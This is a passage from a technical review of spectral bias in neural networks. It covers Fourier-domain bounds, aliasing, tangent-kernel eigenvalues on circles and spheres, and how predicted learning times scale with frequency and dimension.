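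Luo and colleagues multiply both the network and the target by a cutoff function $\chi$, which equals 1 on the region of interest and falls smoothly to 0 around it. The products have ordinary Fourier transforms, and if $\chi$ is smooth enough, it doesn't limit how fast the transforms decay. But $\chi$ can make the constant $C$ in the bound large. If $\chi$ falls from 1 to 0 over a width $w$, its $s$-th derivative must reach at least $s!/w^s$ somewhere, which for $w=0.1$ and $s=4$ is 240,000. Their theorems don't give $C$ explicitly, but derivatives of this size enter it, so the bound can be vacuous until the cutoff frequency is well above $1/w$.

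Setting the network to zero outside a compact (closed and bounded) set, as *How You Start Matters for Generalization* does (Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues, 2022), requires no choice of collar or return path. The edge then dominates the high frequencies, as in the first row of the table, and also affects learning speeds. If training changes the slope of the line, every coefficient changes in proportion to $1/k$. Moving a kink in a ReLU network gives the same power of $k$, but the line has no kink, so a $1/k$ law for the cut-off network is not evidence about kinks.

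Discrete Fourier coefficients contain this edge effect too, because they treat the samples as one period of a repeating function. With 200 samples on $[0,1]$, a mismatch of 1 between the two ends of the output adds about 0.032 to the coefficient at 5 cycles. In the sine-wave experiment of Rahaman and colleagues, the target's coefficient at 5 cycles was 0.5 when all amplitudes were equal, so the edge effect would hardly matter. When the amplitudes rose with frequency, that coefficient was only 0.05, and a mismatch of 1 could make the lowest wave look more than half learned. It wouldn't much change the order in which the higher waves appear to be learned, because the edge effect shrinks with frequency while their amplitudes grow.

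### The loss covers only the data

Over the whole line, Parseval's theorem equates $\int|r(x)|^2dx$ with $\frac{1}{2\pi}\int|\tilde r(k)|^2dk$. Training instead minimises an average over the data, which can be zero while the residual $r$ is large away from the data.

Suppose that all the data lie in $[0,1]$ and that the network fits them exactly. Adding a hat function centred at $x=10$, built from the three units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-9)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-11)$, leaves the loss at zero. Over all space, however, the Fourier transform changes by 0.405 at $k=\pi$, and the integral of the squared residual rises by 2/3. All three units are off on every training point, so their gradients are zero and gradient descent would never remove the hat, whatever else the network learned.

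A small loss therefore does not bound a Fourier transform taken over all space. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem for the squared loss by weighting the residual with the square root of the data density, which makes the loss exactly equal to the integral of the spectrum. But if the density changes abruptly, the weighted residual has high frequencies even when the residual itself is constant. For their other losses, they measure the residual without the density, which, as they note, gives a quantity that does not depend on how the data are distributed.

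Lazzari and Liu (2023), in *Understanding the Spectral Bias of Coordinate Based MLPs Via Training Dynamics*, make the related criticism that Fourier analysis gives only a global view of the properties behind spectral bias. They instead study how the training of ReLU networks relates to the position of features in the signal. For example, the hat at $x=10$ changes the coefficients at almost every frequency, but their sizes don't show that the change is far from the data.

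### Aliasing

Even within $[0,1]$, a finite number of samples leaves the function between them free. Write $F_n$ for the Fourier coefficient of $f$ on the unit interval at $n$ cycles, computed from the whole function. The coefficient computed from $N$ evenly spaced samples is

$$\hat f_n=\sum_{m=-\infty}^{\infty}F_{n+mN}.$$

Each sampled coefficient is the sum of the true coefficients at all frequencies that differ from its own by a multiple of $N$, which is called aliasing. With 200 samples, $\sin(2\pi\cdot190x)$ equals $-\sin(2\pi\cdot10x)$ at the sample points. An error at 190 cycles therefore shows up in the loss, and in any plot of the spectrum, as an error at 10.

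Basri and colleagues give an example with data on a circle. They prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases can't represent any odd frequency from 3 upwards. They then fitted such a network, with 2,000 hidden units, to 51 points of $\cos3\theta$, training only the second layer and keeping the first at its random initial values. The network passed through every point but oscillated wildly between them. At 51 evenly spaced points, $\cos3\theta$ has the same values as $\cos48\theta$, which the network can represent because 48 is even. A spectrum computed from those points would therefore show frequency 3 as perfectly learned, even though the network can't represent it.

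For a spectral bound, this means the loss can only drive a sum of coefficients to the right value, and the unsampled spectrum need not converge.

### A theorem for every differentiable model

Extension by zero allows a much more general theorem than the ReLU and tanh results. Ramasinghe and colleagues consider any family of functions $f_\theta(\mathbf x)$ that are continuous in $\mathbf x$ and differentiable almost everywhere, with a parameter gradient that is bounded on every compact set. This covers all the usual networks, whatever their depth, width or activation. The data lie in a compact set $B$, and $g_\theta$ equals $f_\theta$ on $B$ and zero outside it.

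Training is gradient flow on a differentiable loss $c$, averaged over $n$ examples $(\mathbf x_i,y_i)$. With the tangent kernel $K(\mathbf x,\mathbf x')=\nabla_\theta g(\mathbf x)\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\mathbf x')$, the output changes as

$$\frac{dg(\mathbf x)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nK(\mathbf x,\mathbf x_i)\,c'\big(g(\mathbf x_i),y_i\big).$$

This equation holds at any width because it uses only the chain rule. The theorem states that the Fourier transform of $dg/dt$ tends to zero as $\|\mathbf k\|\to\infty$.

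The proof uses the fact that the transform of $dg/dt$ is the rate of change of the transform of $g$. The kernel is bounded on $B$, because each gradient is, and zero outside $B$. So $dg/dt$ is bounded and is zero outside a bounded set, which makes it integrable. By the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, the transform of any integrable function vanishes at infinity.

The lemma itself rests on a simple fact about waves. Shifting a function $u$ of one variable by half a wavelength, $\pi/k$, flips the sign of its coefficient at $k$. Averaging the two expressions for the coefficient gives

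$$|\tilde u(k)|\le\frac12\int\left|u(x)-u\!\left(x-\frac{\pi}{k}\right)\right|dx .$$

As $k$ grows, the shift shrinks and the right-hand side goes to zero for any integrable function. The rate depends on $u$, and integrability alone does not give one. Rahaman and colleagues used the same shift in an early version of their paper for functions with bounded slope, where the difference is at most proportional to $1/k$.

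### Why the theorem does not put low frequencies first

Ramasinghe and colleagues describe their result as the first completely general proof of spectral bias. It is general, but it proves much less than the name suggests. Take a model with two parameters,

$$f(x)=a\cos x+100\,b\cos50x,$$

trained on evenly spaced points over one period. It satisfies every condition of the theorem. The response of the fast wave to its parameter is 100 times that of the slow one, so under gradient flow the error at frequency 50 shrinks 10,000 times as fast as the error at frequency 1. The theorem holds because the change does fade out far above 50. What happens between 1 and 50 is outside its reach.

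Knowing the rate of decay would not solve this problem. For a function whose rises and falls add up to $V$, the shift argument gives $|\tilde u(k)|\le\pi V/2k$, so most models one would want to train have a $1/k$ bound. For $100\cos50x$ on one period, $V$ is about 20,000 without counting the edges, and at $k=50$ the bound is about twice the actual coefficient. Like the earlier upper limits, this bound doesn't determine which wave is learned first. A ReLU network differs from this model in the size of its responses at moderate frequencies, which depends on the activation, the weights and the training data.

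### Sinusoidal and Gaussian networks

The same paper tests the theorem on networks that replace ReLU with a sine or a Gaussian bump, which people use to store images and 3D scenes because they fit fine detail quickly. Ramasinghe and colleagues first trained ReLU, sinusoidal and Gaussian networks on a dense sample of six sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 30 cycles per unit length. All three learned the lower frequencies first, though at rates that varied with the activation and the starting weights. The theorem makes no prediction about frequencies between 5 and 30, so this result is better read as a separate finding, though they present it as confirmation of the theorem.

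All three types of network had 256 units per layer and were trained by stochastic gradient descent on only 8 points from $3\sin(0.4\pi x)+5\sin(0.2\pi x)$. The ReLU network fit a smooth curve through the points at every depth, while the sinusoidal and Gaussian networks gave increasingly erratic curves as layers were added. Before training, the spectra of the sinusoidal and Gaussian networks also had more high-frequency energy at greater depth, whereas the ReLU network started with mostly low frequencies at every depth.

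Ramasinghe and colleagues conclude that the starting spectrum largely determines how smooth the final function is, and that the good generalisation of ReLU networks is "merely a consequence" of starting with low frequencies. To test this, they trained a ReLU network on samples of $\sin\pi x$ spaced one unit apart. From an ordinary random start, it recovered $\sin\pi x$. In a second run, they first trained the network to output $\sin10\pi x$, then trained it on the same samples. It added the slow wave and left the fast one untouched, so the result fitted every sample but was badly wrong between them.

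Aliasing explains why the fast wave survived. The samples must be at half-integers, where $\sin\pi x$ alternates between 1 and −1, because at whole numbers it is zero. At half-integers $\sin10\pi x$ is also zero, so the fast wave didn't affect the loss and gradient descent didn't remove it. The experiment shows convincingly that training doesn't remove frequencies that leave the network's values at the training points unchanged. It is weaker evidence about networks whose unwanted high frequencies do change those values.

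Results for Gaussian networks partly support the claim about initialisation. These networks learned erratic functions from a standard random initialisation, which includes high frequencies, but fitted the samples smoothly when their starting weights were small. In an appendix, however, a Gaussian network that had first learned to output a constant, and so also started with almost no high frequencies, still converged to an erratic function. Ramasinghe and colleagues attribute this to its learning speed falling off too slowly with frequency, so that high frequencies began to change before the low ones had converged. A smooth fit therefore depends on the relative learning speeds of different frequencies as well as on a smooth start, and the theorem does not specify those speeds.

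Their evidence from image classifiers is more indirect. They trained nine standard architectures on randomly shuffled labels and then on the correct labels. Every model reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 86.7% to 80.9% for DenseNet and from 86.7% to 49.3% for ConvMixer. Nobody can compute the full spectrum of a function of thousands of pixel values, so they infer higher frequencies from larger gradients of the output with respect to the image. Larger gradients don't require higher frequencies, because multiplying a network's output by ten also multiplies its gradients by ten. High starting frequencies are a plausible cause of the drop in accuracy, but training on random labels also changes much more than the spectrum, so this experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

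*On Regularizing Coordinate-MLPs*, which shares three authors with this paper, reports similar experiments but attributes the preference for smooth functions to the architecture. The two interpretations are compatible because the choice of activation largely determines both the spectrum of a randomly initialised network and how strongly each frequency responds to training.

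## Predicted learning times from the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel

Except for the one-layer model with fixed biases, the results so far only bound how fast a network can learn a frequency. If the tangent kernel stays constant during training, the chain rule gives the actual speed, because the residual then obeys a linear equation that can be solved before training starts. Very wide networks nearly meet this condition, which is called the fixed-kernel regime. In 2019, one group solved the equation for wide ReLU networks on almost any data set, and another used the solution to calculate how long a network takes to learn each frequency.

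### A kernel that stays constant

For two inputs, the tangent kernel is $K(\mathbf x,\mathbf x')=\nabla_\theta f(\mathbf x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\mathbf x')$. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, work it out for a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and no biases:

$$f(\mathbf x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\max(0,\mathbf w_r\cdot\mathbf x).$$

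Every input has length 1. Each output weight $a_r$ is set to $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Gradient descent trains only the input weights $\mathbf w_r$, which start as random normal vectors whose entries have standard deviation $\kappa$. The loss is half the sum of the squared residuals, $\frac12\sum_i r_i^2$, so it grows with the number of examples $n$, unlike the averaged loss used earlier.

One step of size $\eta$ changes each weight vector by

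$$\Delta\mathbf w_r=-\eta\,\frac{a_r}{\sqrt m}\sum_i r_i\,\mathbf 1[\mathbf w_r\cdot\mathbf x_i\ge0]\,\mathbf x_i ,$$

where the indicator is 1 if unit $r$ is on for example $i$ and 0 otherwise. Putting these changes back into the network gives the change in its output at example $j$. The signs disappear because $a_r^2=1$. If no unit switches on or off during the step, the result is

$$\Delta f(\mathbf x_j)=-\eta\sum_i H_{ji}\,r_i,\qquad H_{ij}=\mathbf x_i\cdot\mathbf x_j\times(\text{share of units on for both }i\text{ and }j).$$

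The $n\times n$ matrix $H$ is the tangent kernel evaluated at the training examples. With random weights and a very large $m$, the share of units settles at a probability. Whether a unit is on for $\mathbf x_i$ depends only on whether its weight vector lies within 90 degrees of $\mathbf x_i$. If the two inputs are an angle $\theta_{ij}$ apart, the directions that satisfy both conditions cover an angle of $\pi-\theta_{ij}$ out of a full turn of $2\pi$. The limiting matrix is therefore

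$$H^\infty_{ij}=\cos\theta_{ij}\,\frac{\pi-\theta_{ij}}{2\pi}.$$

This matrix depends on the inputs alone, so one can compute it without knowing the labels or running the network.

$H$ stays close to $H^\infty$ because of the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in the network. In the proof, each weight vector moves by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt m$, while the output adds up $m$ of these changes. A wide network can therefore change its output a lot while hardly any units switch on or off. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel in 2018 and argued that it also stays constant in networks with several hidden layers, in the limit where every layer becomes infinitely wide.

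### One factor per eigenvector

With a constant kernel and an output that starts near zero, each step multiplies the residual vector by the same matrix:

$$\mathbf r(t+1)=(I-\eta H^\infty)\,\mathbf r(t),\qquad \mathbf r(0)=-\mathbf y .$$

An eigenvector $\mathbf v_i$ of $H^\infty$ is a pattern of values on the training examples that the matrix only rescales, by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The part of the residual along $\mathbf v_i$ therefore shrinks by the factor $1-\eta\lambda_i$ at every step, whatever happens along the other eigenvectors. Arora and colleagues prove that the real network follows this rule closely:

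$$\|\mathbf r(t)\|=\sqrt{\sum_i(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}(\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf y)^2}\;\pm\epsilon\qquad\text{for all }t .$$

The theorem holds with high probability over the random initialization. It requires a positive smallest eigenvalue, small initial weights, a small step size and an extremely wide network.

Because of the $\pm\epsilon$, this result limits the error from above and below at every step, unlike the earlier bounds. If the labels form a single eigenvector, it therefore gives the learning time itself, to within the tolerance. An earlier theorem by Du and colleagues covered the same network but gave only an upper limit on the loss. That limit shrinks at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue, so it is the same for every set of labels.

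Arora and colleagues tested how the speed of learning depends on the labels, using two classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. As predicted, gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones. It was slowest on labels made from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Two classes of CIFAR photographs gave similar results. These eigenvectors are patterns over a particular set of images and have no frequency, so connecting the theorem to spectral bias requires data for which the eigenvectors are known.

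### Waves on a circle

Basri and colleagues placed the data evenly on a circle, where an input is $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ and a target of frequency $k$ completes $k$ cycles in one trip round. The kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so it has the form $h(\theta-\theta')$. Applying it to a wave gives

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}h(\theta-\theta')\,e^{ik\theta'}d\theta'=e^{ik\theta}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}h(s)\,e^{-iks}ds .$$

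Applying the kernel to the wave only multiplies it by a number, so the wave is an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the kernel's Fourier coefficient at that frequency. Each frequency above zero has two eigenfunctions, a sine and a cosine, with the same eigenvalue. For evenly spaced points the same argument works with sums in place of integrals, since each row of $H^\infty$ is a shifted copy of the row above. Xie, Liang and Song pointed out in 2017 that when data are spread evenly over a sphere of any dimension, the eigenfunctions are the corresponding waves on that sphere. The argument fails for uneven data, because the points then don't weight all angles equally.

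The eigenvalues come from integrating $h(\theta)=\cos\theta\,(\pi-|\theta|)/2\pi$ against a cosine. Write $a_k=\frac1\pi\int h(\theta)\cos k\theta\,d\theta$. The eigenvalue of the $n\times n$ matrix is then $\lambda_k\approx na_k/2$ for every $k\ge1$, and

$$a_1=\frac14,\qquad a_k=\frac{2(k^2+1)}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}\ \ (k\ge2\text{ even}),\qquad a_k=0\ \ (k\ge3\text{ odd}).$$

The zeros correspond to the frequencies that a network without biases can't represent. They follow from the identity $\max(0,u)=\frac12u+\frac12|u|$. With $u=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x$, the first part is a wave of frequency 1. The second part has the same value at opposite points of the circle, so it contains only even frequencies.

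On a finite set of points, the odd eigenvalues aren't exactly zero. With 1,001 evenly spaced points, frequency 3 has the same sampled values as frequency 998, which is even, so the matrix gives it a tiny eigenvalue. Adding up all such aliases gives an eigenvalue of about $1/(4n)$ for $n$ points, roughly 31,000 times smaller than that of frequency 4. Basri and colleagues stopped training on odd frequencies after 1,800 steps of size 0.01 because the error had not fallen significantly. By this estimate, it should have fallen by less than half a percent.

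The authors of these convergence theorems had left out biases on the ground that one can always append a constant to each input. Basri and colleagues did append one, replacing $\mathbf x$ by $(\mathbf x,1)/\sqrt2$, and found that it changes the eigenvalues substantially. The biases start at zero, so they don't affect which units are on at the start. They change the kernel to $(1+\cos\theta)(\pi-|\theta|)/4\pi$, and the coefficients become

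$$c_1=\frac18+\frac1{\pi^2},\qquad c_k=\frac{k^2+1}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}\ \ (k\ge2\text{ even}),\qquad c_k=\frac1{\pi^2k^2}\ \ (k\ge3\text{ odd}).$$

In the formula, the input weights contribute only to frequency 1 and the even frequencies, including 0. The odd frequencies from 3 upwards depend entirely on the biases, and frequency 1 depends on both.

| Frequency | $a_k$, no bias | Time relative to $k=1$ | $c_k$, with bias | Time relative to $k=1$ |
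|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 2.2 | 0.0563 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0 | never | 0.0113 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.0153 | 16 | 0.00766 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | never | 0.00405 | 56 |
| 14 | 0.00105 | 238 | 0.000525 | 431 |
| 101 | 0 | never | 0.00000993 | 23,000 |

The Fourier coefficients of both kernels decay as $1/k^2$ wherever they aren't zero. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, trace this exponent to a kink in the kernel at zero angle. Two nearby inputs activate slightly different sets of units, and the difference grows in proportion to the angle $|\theta|$ between them. A kink produces Fourier coefficients that fall as $1/k^2$, as in the hat function.

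The same kink argument explains why the bias matters. Without bias, the slope of the kernel drops by $1/\pi$ at both $\theta=0$ and $\theta=\pi$. The contributions of these two kinks add at even frequencies and cancel at odd ones. With bias, the factor $\cos\theta$ in the kernel becomes $(1+\cos\theta)/2$, which is zero at $\theta=\pi$. This removes the kink there, and the remaining kink at $\theta=0$ contributes to every frequency.

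### From eigenvalues to times

To leave a fraction $\delta$ of the starting error, the number of steps $t$ must satisfy $(1-\eta\lambda)^t=\delta$. For small $\eta\lambda$ this gives

$$t\approx\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\eta\lambda}.$$

Reducing the error to 5% of its initial value takes $3.0/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. The step size and the number of examples scale the learning times of all frequencies by the same factor, so the ratio of two learning times depends only on the kernel. On the circle, $\lambda_k$ falls as $1/k^2$, so learning time grows as $k^2$.

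For the network with biases, frequency 14 should take $c_4/c_{14}\approx14.6$ times as long as frequency 4. The square law would give $(14/4)^2=12.25$. The prediction is higher because the eigenvalues of low even frequencies are larger than $1/\pi^2k^2$, by 21% at $k=4$ and by 1.5% at $k=14$. Frequency 101 should take about 23,000 times as long as frequency 1, over twice the 10,201 given by the square law. Most of that excess comes from frequency 1, which the weights and the biases learn together.

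These formulas also apply to a target that contains several waves. On the circle, each wave decays at its own rate, independently of the others, so the network starts learning all of them at the first step. For the three-sine target with frequencies 1, 3 and 5, when the error at $k=1$ has fallen to 5% of its starting size, 86% of the error at $k=3$ and 95% of the error at $k=5$ remain. The rates are so far apart that the plots look as if the network learned one frequency after another.

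Amplitude affects learning time much less than frequency does. To bring an error of size $A$ below a fixed level $\delta$, the network needs $\log(A/\delta)/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Making $A$ ten times larger adds only $2.3/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, while raising the frequency tenfold multiplies the number of steps by about 100. This may explain why Rahaman and colleagues saw networks learn low frequencies first even when the amplitude rose tenfold from the lowest frequency to the highest. Their data lay on an interval and they trained with Adam, though, so the formula doesn't strictly cover their case.

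### The update bound as a rate

The eigenvalues are closely related to the bound on each gradient update. On the circle, the terms that mix frequencies in the chain rule vanish, so the damping coefficient $K_{kk}=\|\nabla_\theta\hat f_k\|^2$ alone sets the speed. With the summed loss used here,

$$\lambda_k=n\,\|\nabla_\theta\hat f_k\|^2 .$$

A mode's eigenvalue is the squared length of its gradient times the number of examples. If the gradient's length falls as $1/k$, the eigenvalue falls as $1/k^2$ and the learning time grows as $k^2$.

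For odd frequencies $k\ge3$, the kernel calculation gives $\|\nabla_\theta\hat f_k\|=1/(\sqrt2\,\pi k)\approx0.225/k$ for the network with biases. The update bound gave only $\|\nabla_\theta\hat f_k\|\le G/k$ for some constant $G$.

For a single wave, the earlier minimum time is about a third of the time predicted by the fixed kernel. Gradient flow on the averaged loss needs at least $k^2/(2G^2)$, which is $\pi^2k^2$ for $G=0.225$, and removing 95% of the error with the fixed kernel takes $\log(20)\,\pi^2k^2$. The two are close because the parameter updates fit only this wave. When the target is a single cosine, the velocity points along the cosine part of the response, and the coefficient moves at 71% of the speed limit set by the lengths of the velocity and the response. The rest of the response belongs to the sine of the same frequency, which the target doesn't contain.

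The weights must also move further to learn a higher frequency. Arora and colleagues show that the total distance from the starting weights to the solution is about $\sqrt{\mathbf y^{\mathsf T}(H^\infty)^{-1}\mathbf y}$. For the target $\cos k\theta$ with odd $k\ge3$ in the network with biases, this expression equals $\pi k$. In a layer of 4,000 units, each unit's weights and bias need to move by about 0.25 on average for $k=5$, but by about 5 for $k=101$. The assumption of a constant kernel is therefore safer for low frequencies than for high ones.

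The squared-gradient rule also covers networks whose kinks can't move. *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) fixes the biases of a one-input ReLU network on $[-1,1]$ and trains only its output weights. The kernel is the overlap between two ReLU units as a function of their kink positions. Differentiating it four times leaves a delta function, so every eigenfunction $\phi$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ satisfies $\phi''''=\phi/\mu$. The solutions are close to sines and cosines of frequency $w=\mu^{-1/4}$, so the eigenvalue is $w^{-4}$. This is the square of the output weights' $1/k^2$ response, so learning times grow as $k^4$, as in the earlier model with fixed biases.

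When the waves aren't eigenfunctions, $K_{kk}$ is only an average over eigenvalues, and the average can be badly misleading. Wang and Gu prove, for models with fixed functions and trainable output weights, that the time to reduce the error on a single-wave target to a fraction $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$T_\varepsilon(k)\ge\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{-\log(1-\eta\bar\lambda_k)},$$

where $\bar\lambda_k$ is the average eigenvalue of the part of the wave that the model can represent. The two sides agree only if the whole of that part has a single eigenvalue (apart from rounding up to a whole step). Suppose a wave lies half along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 and half along one with eigenvalue 0.01. The average is 0.505, which suggests that the error falls to 5% after about $6/\eta$ steps. The slow half actually takes about $230/\eta$.

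### Timing single waves

Basri and colleagues tested the square law by training a separate network on a pure wave of each frequency and counting the epochs until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. Most runs used 1,001 training points. For the deep networks, they placed the circle at a random angle in a 30-dimensional space. They also tried data on an ordinary sphere, where the same kind of calculation predicts that learning time grows as $k^3$.

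| Network | Data | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 4,000 units, no bias | circle | 2 | 2.15 |
| One hidden layer, 4,000 units, bias | circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Five hidden layers of 256 units | circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers of 256 units | circle | 2 | 2.11 |
| Same residual network, cross-entropy loss | circle | not covered | 2.34 |
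| One hidden layer, 16,000 units, no bias | sphere | 3 | 2.74 |
| One hidden layer, 16,000 units, bias | sphere | 3 | 2.87 |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers of 256 units, 5,000 points | sphere | 3 | 3.13 |

A residual network adds shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it. The networks without bias have an exponent only for the even frequencies, because they never finished learning the odd ones. For the cross-entropy runs, Basri and colleagues turned each wave into two classes, its peaks and its troughs, and left out the points in between. They write their growth estimates in the form $O(k^{2.15})$, using the notation for a fitted growth rate rather than an upper limit.

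Where there is a prediction, the measured exponents are all within 0.3 of it. On the circle, the difference between exponents of 1.94 and 2.15 is a factor of about 2.6 in learning time over a hundredfold range of frequencies, while the times grow about 10,000-fold. The exact formula also predicts an exponent slightly above 2 for low even frequencies, averaging 2.14 between $k=4$ and $k=14$. The deep networks are the more impressive result, since the calculation was for one hidden layer and a width of 256 is far below what the theorem requires.

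The experiments tested the exponents but not the absolute learning times. Basri and colleagues multiplied each theoretical curve by a constant fitted to the measurements, which they attribute to the length of a gradient step, as affected by the learning rate and the number of examples, for instance. For the shallow networks, however, the theory determines this constant. With 1,001 points, a step size of 0.01 and the summed loss, the network with biases should reduce the error at frequency 14 to 5% after about 1,140 steps. Comparing that number with the measured one would have been a harder test. The exponents are also little evidence for the 5% criterion, because under exponential decay a different threshold changes every learning time by the same factor.

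The runs also differed from the theorem's conditions at the start of training. The theorem requires initial weights small enough for the output to start near zero, but in the shallow network without bias, $\kappa$ was 1, which gives a starting output with a typical size of about 0.7, as large as the wave it had to learn. Basri and colleagues report that the lowest frequencies took slightly longer to learn than predicted, and that the initialisation affected them most.

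One of their illustrations fits the law poorly. They trained a network on the sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the lower frequency after 50 epochs and the whole function only after about 22,000, a ratio of 440, while the ratio predicted from the eigenvalues is 14.6. A stricter standard for the second fit can't explain the difference. If the lower frequency was within 5% after 50 epochs, then by the law the higher one should have been within 5% after about 730, and its error should have been negligible long before epoch 22,000. The illustration wasn't one of the timed experiments, but it shows a case they left out, a target with two frequencies learned in one run.

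In *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, Duraisamy (2026) timed how long a network took to learn several waves in one run. The target was a sum of four sines on $[0,1]$ with equal amplitudes and 1, 3, 7 and 15 cycles, and the network was a four-layer tanh network with 128 hidden units. Duraisamy estimated an eigenvalue for each wave by computing $K_{kk}$ on 256 points and found that the eigenvalues decayed as $k^{-2.01}$. In training, the wave with 15 cycles took 158 times as many iterations as the wave with one cycle, against a prediction of 225. The measured ratio was 30% below the prediction, which is good agreement over a range of this size and better than any bound could give.

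The explanation of the exponent is less convincing. Duraisamy describes $k^{-2}$ as the theoretical prediction for smooth activations, but according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, the eigenvalues decay polynomially for ReLU and exponentially for infinitely smooth activations such as tanh. The edges of the interval probably account for the measured exponent. The gradient of a tanh network with respect to a parameter usually has different values at 0 and 1, so its Fourier coefficients fall as $1/k$. Their squares fall as $1/k^2$ for any smooth network on an interval. The waves also aren't eigenfunctions, so $K_{kk}$ is an average of eigenvalues and gives only a minimum time. The observed times agree with it reasonably well, but the experiment doesn't measure how fast the kernel's true eigenvalues decay.

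### A guarantee for any target

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove a version of the result that covers random data and any target. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, and gradient descent trains both layers. They use the eigenfunctions of the kernel over the whole data distribution, in decreasing order of eigenvalue. Arora and colleagues instead use eigenvectors that depend on which examples are in the training set, which makes it hard to attach frequencies to them.

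Pick a cutoff between two different eigenvalues and keep the first $P$ eigenfunctions. Let $R_P(T)$ be the root-mean-square size of the part of the residual that lies along them after $T$ steps, and $Y_P$ the size of the corresponding part of the target. With enough examples and a wide enough network, and with a suitably scaled step size, the theorem gives with high probability

$$R_P(T)\le2\,(1-\lambda_P)^T\,Y_P+\epsilon ,$$

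where $\lambda_P$ is the smallest of the $P$ eigenvalues. The bound holds whatever the rest of the target looks like. A target can have strong high-frequency parts that the network never learns, and gradient descent still learns the low-frequency parts at the guaranteed rate. This also allows narrower networks than the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which needs a width sufficient to fit every example.

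The update bound gives a minimum learning time, and this theorem gives a maximum. It guarantees that the network learns low frequencies by a certain time but doesn't prove that high frequencies take longer. The accompanying eigenvalue estimates are also one-sided. The paper proves that on a sphere of dimension $D$, the nonzero eigenvalues fall no faster than $k^{-D-1}$ for large $k$, which is the circle's $k^{-2}$ when $D=1$. This again gives only an upper limit on learning times, although Cao and colleagues describe the result in their conclusion as the exact order of the convergence rate. For the circle, the exact eigenvalues of Basri and colleagues give the lower limit.

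The bound uses the group's smallest eigenvalue for every frequency in the group, so a high cutoff gives a pessimistic time for the lowest frequencies. Lowering the cutoff fixes this, and applying the theorem at each cutoff in turn gives a guaranteed time for each frequency group.

Cao and colleagues tested the predicted order of learning and the shape of the error curves by training a network with 4,096 hidden units. They used plain gradient descent on 1,000 points spread evenly over the unit sphere in ten-dimensional space. The target was a sum of spherical harmonics, the sphere's version of sines and cosines, of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The error fell to zero first at degree 1, then at degree 2 and last at degree 4, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes. After they smoothed out the oscillations, the curves were close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, as expected if the error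 shrinks by a constant factor per step. They didn't compare the slopes with the calculated eigenvalues.

When targets were built from cosines or powers, which contain many degrees at once, some of the errors didn't fall steadily at the start of training. Cao and colleagues attribute this to parts of the target that they weren't tracking. The harmonics are only approximately orthogonal on 1,000 random points, so errors at one degree can affect those at another until they have died away.

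Kalvankar (2026) studies the same circle problem in the thesis *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* and finds that a kernel frozen at its starting value stays close to the Fourier prediction at low frequencies, even when the width and the number of samples are finite. The prediction breaks down only when the kernel can change during training.

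## How data density, dimension, depth and activation change the predicted times

The $k^2$ law applies to a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and data spread evenly around a circle. As long as the tangent kernel stays fixed, similar calculations work for other data, deeper networks, other activations and other losses. Some of these changes alter the exponent of $k$, while others alter only the constant in front or the frequency at which the power law sets in.

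### Dimension

On the circle, moving a kink changes the output at frequency $k$ by about $1/k$, and the eigenvalue is the square of that response. On a sphere of dimension $D$, the squared response still adds up to about $1/k^2$ over all the patterns of frequency $k$, but more patterns share it. These patterns are the spherical harmonics of degree $k$. The circle has two at each frequency, an ordinary sphere has $2k+1$, and in general their number grows as $k^{D-1}$. When the data cover the sphere evenly, every harmonic of the same degree gets an equal share, so each eigenvalue falls as

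$$\frac{1}{k^2}\times\frac{1}{k^{D-1}}=\frac{1}{k^{D+1}},$$

and the learning time grows as $k^{D+1}$.

Published versions of this law look different because researchers count dimensions differently. In 2019 Basri and colleagues wrote $\mathbb S^d$ for a sphere of dimension $d$ and concluded, from eigenvalues computed up to $k=1000$, that times grow "roughly as $k^d$". But they also derived $k^2$ for $d=1$ and measured exponents close to 3 for $d=2$, which fits $k^{d+1}$. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, write $\mathbb S^{d-1}$ for the sphere in $d$-dimensional space and give $k^d$, which is $k^{D+1}$ for a sphere of dimension $D$. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, use the same convention and credit Bietti and Mairal (2019) with eigenvalues that fall as $k^{-d}$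 for one hidden layer. These results all imply that times grow as $k^{D+1}$, except the 2019 wording, whose exponent is one too low.

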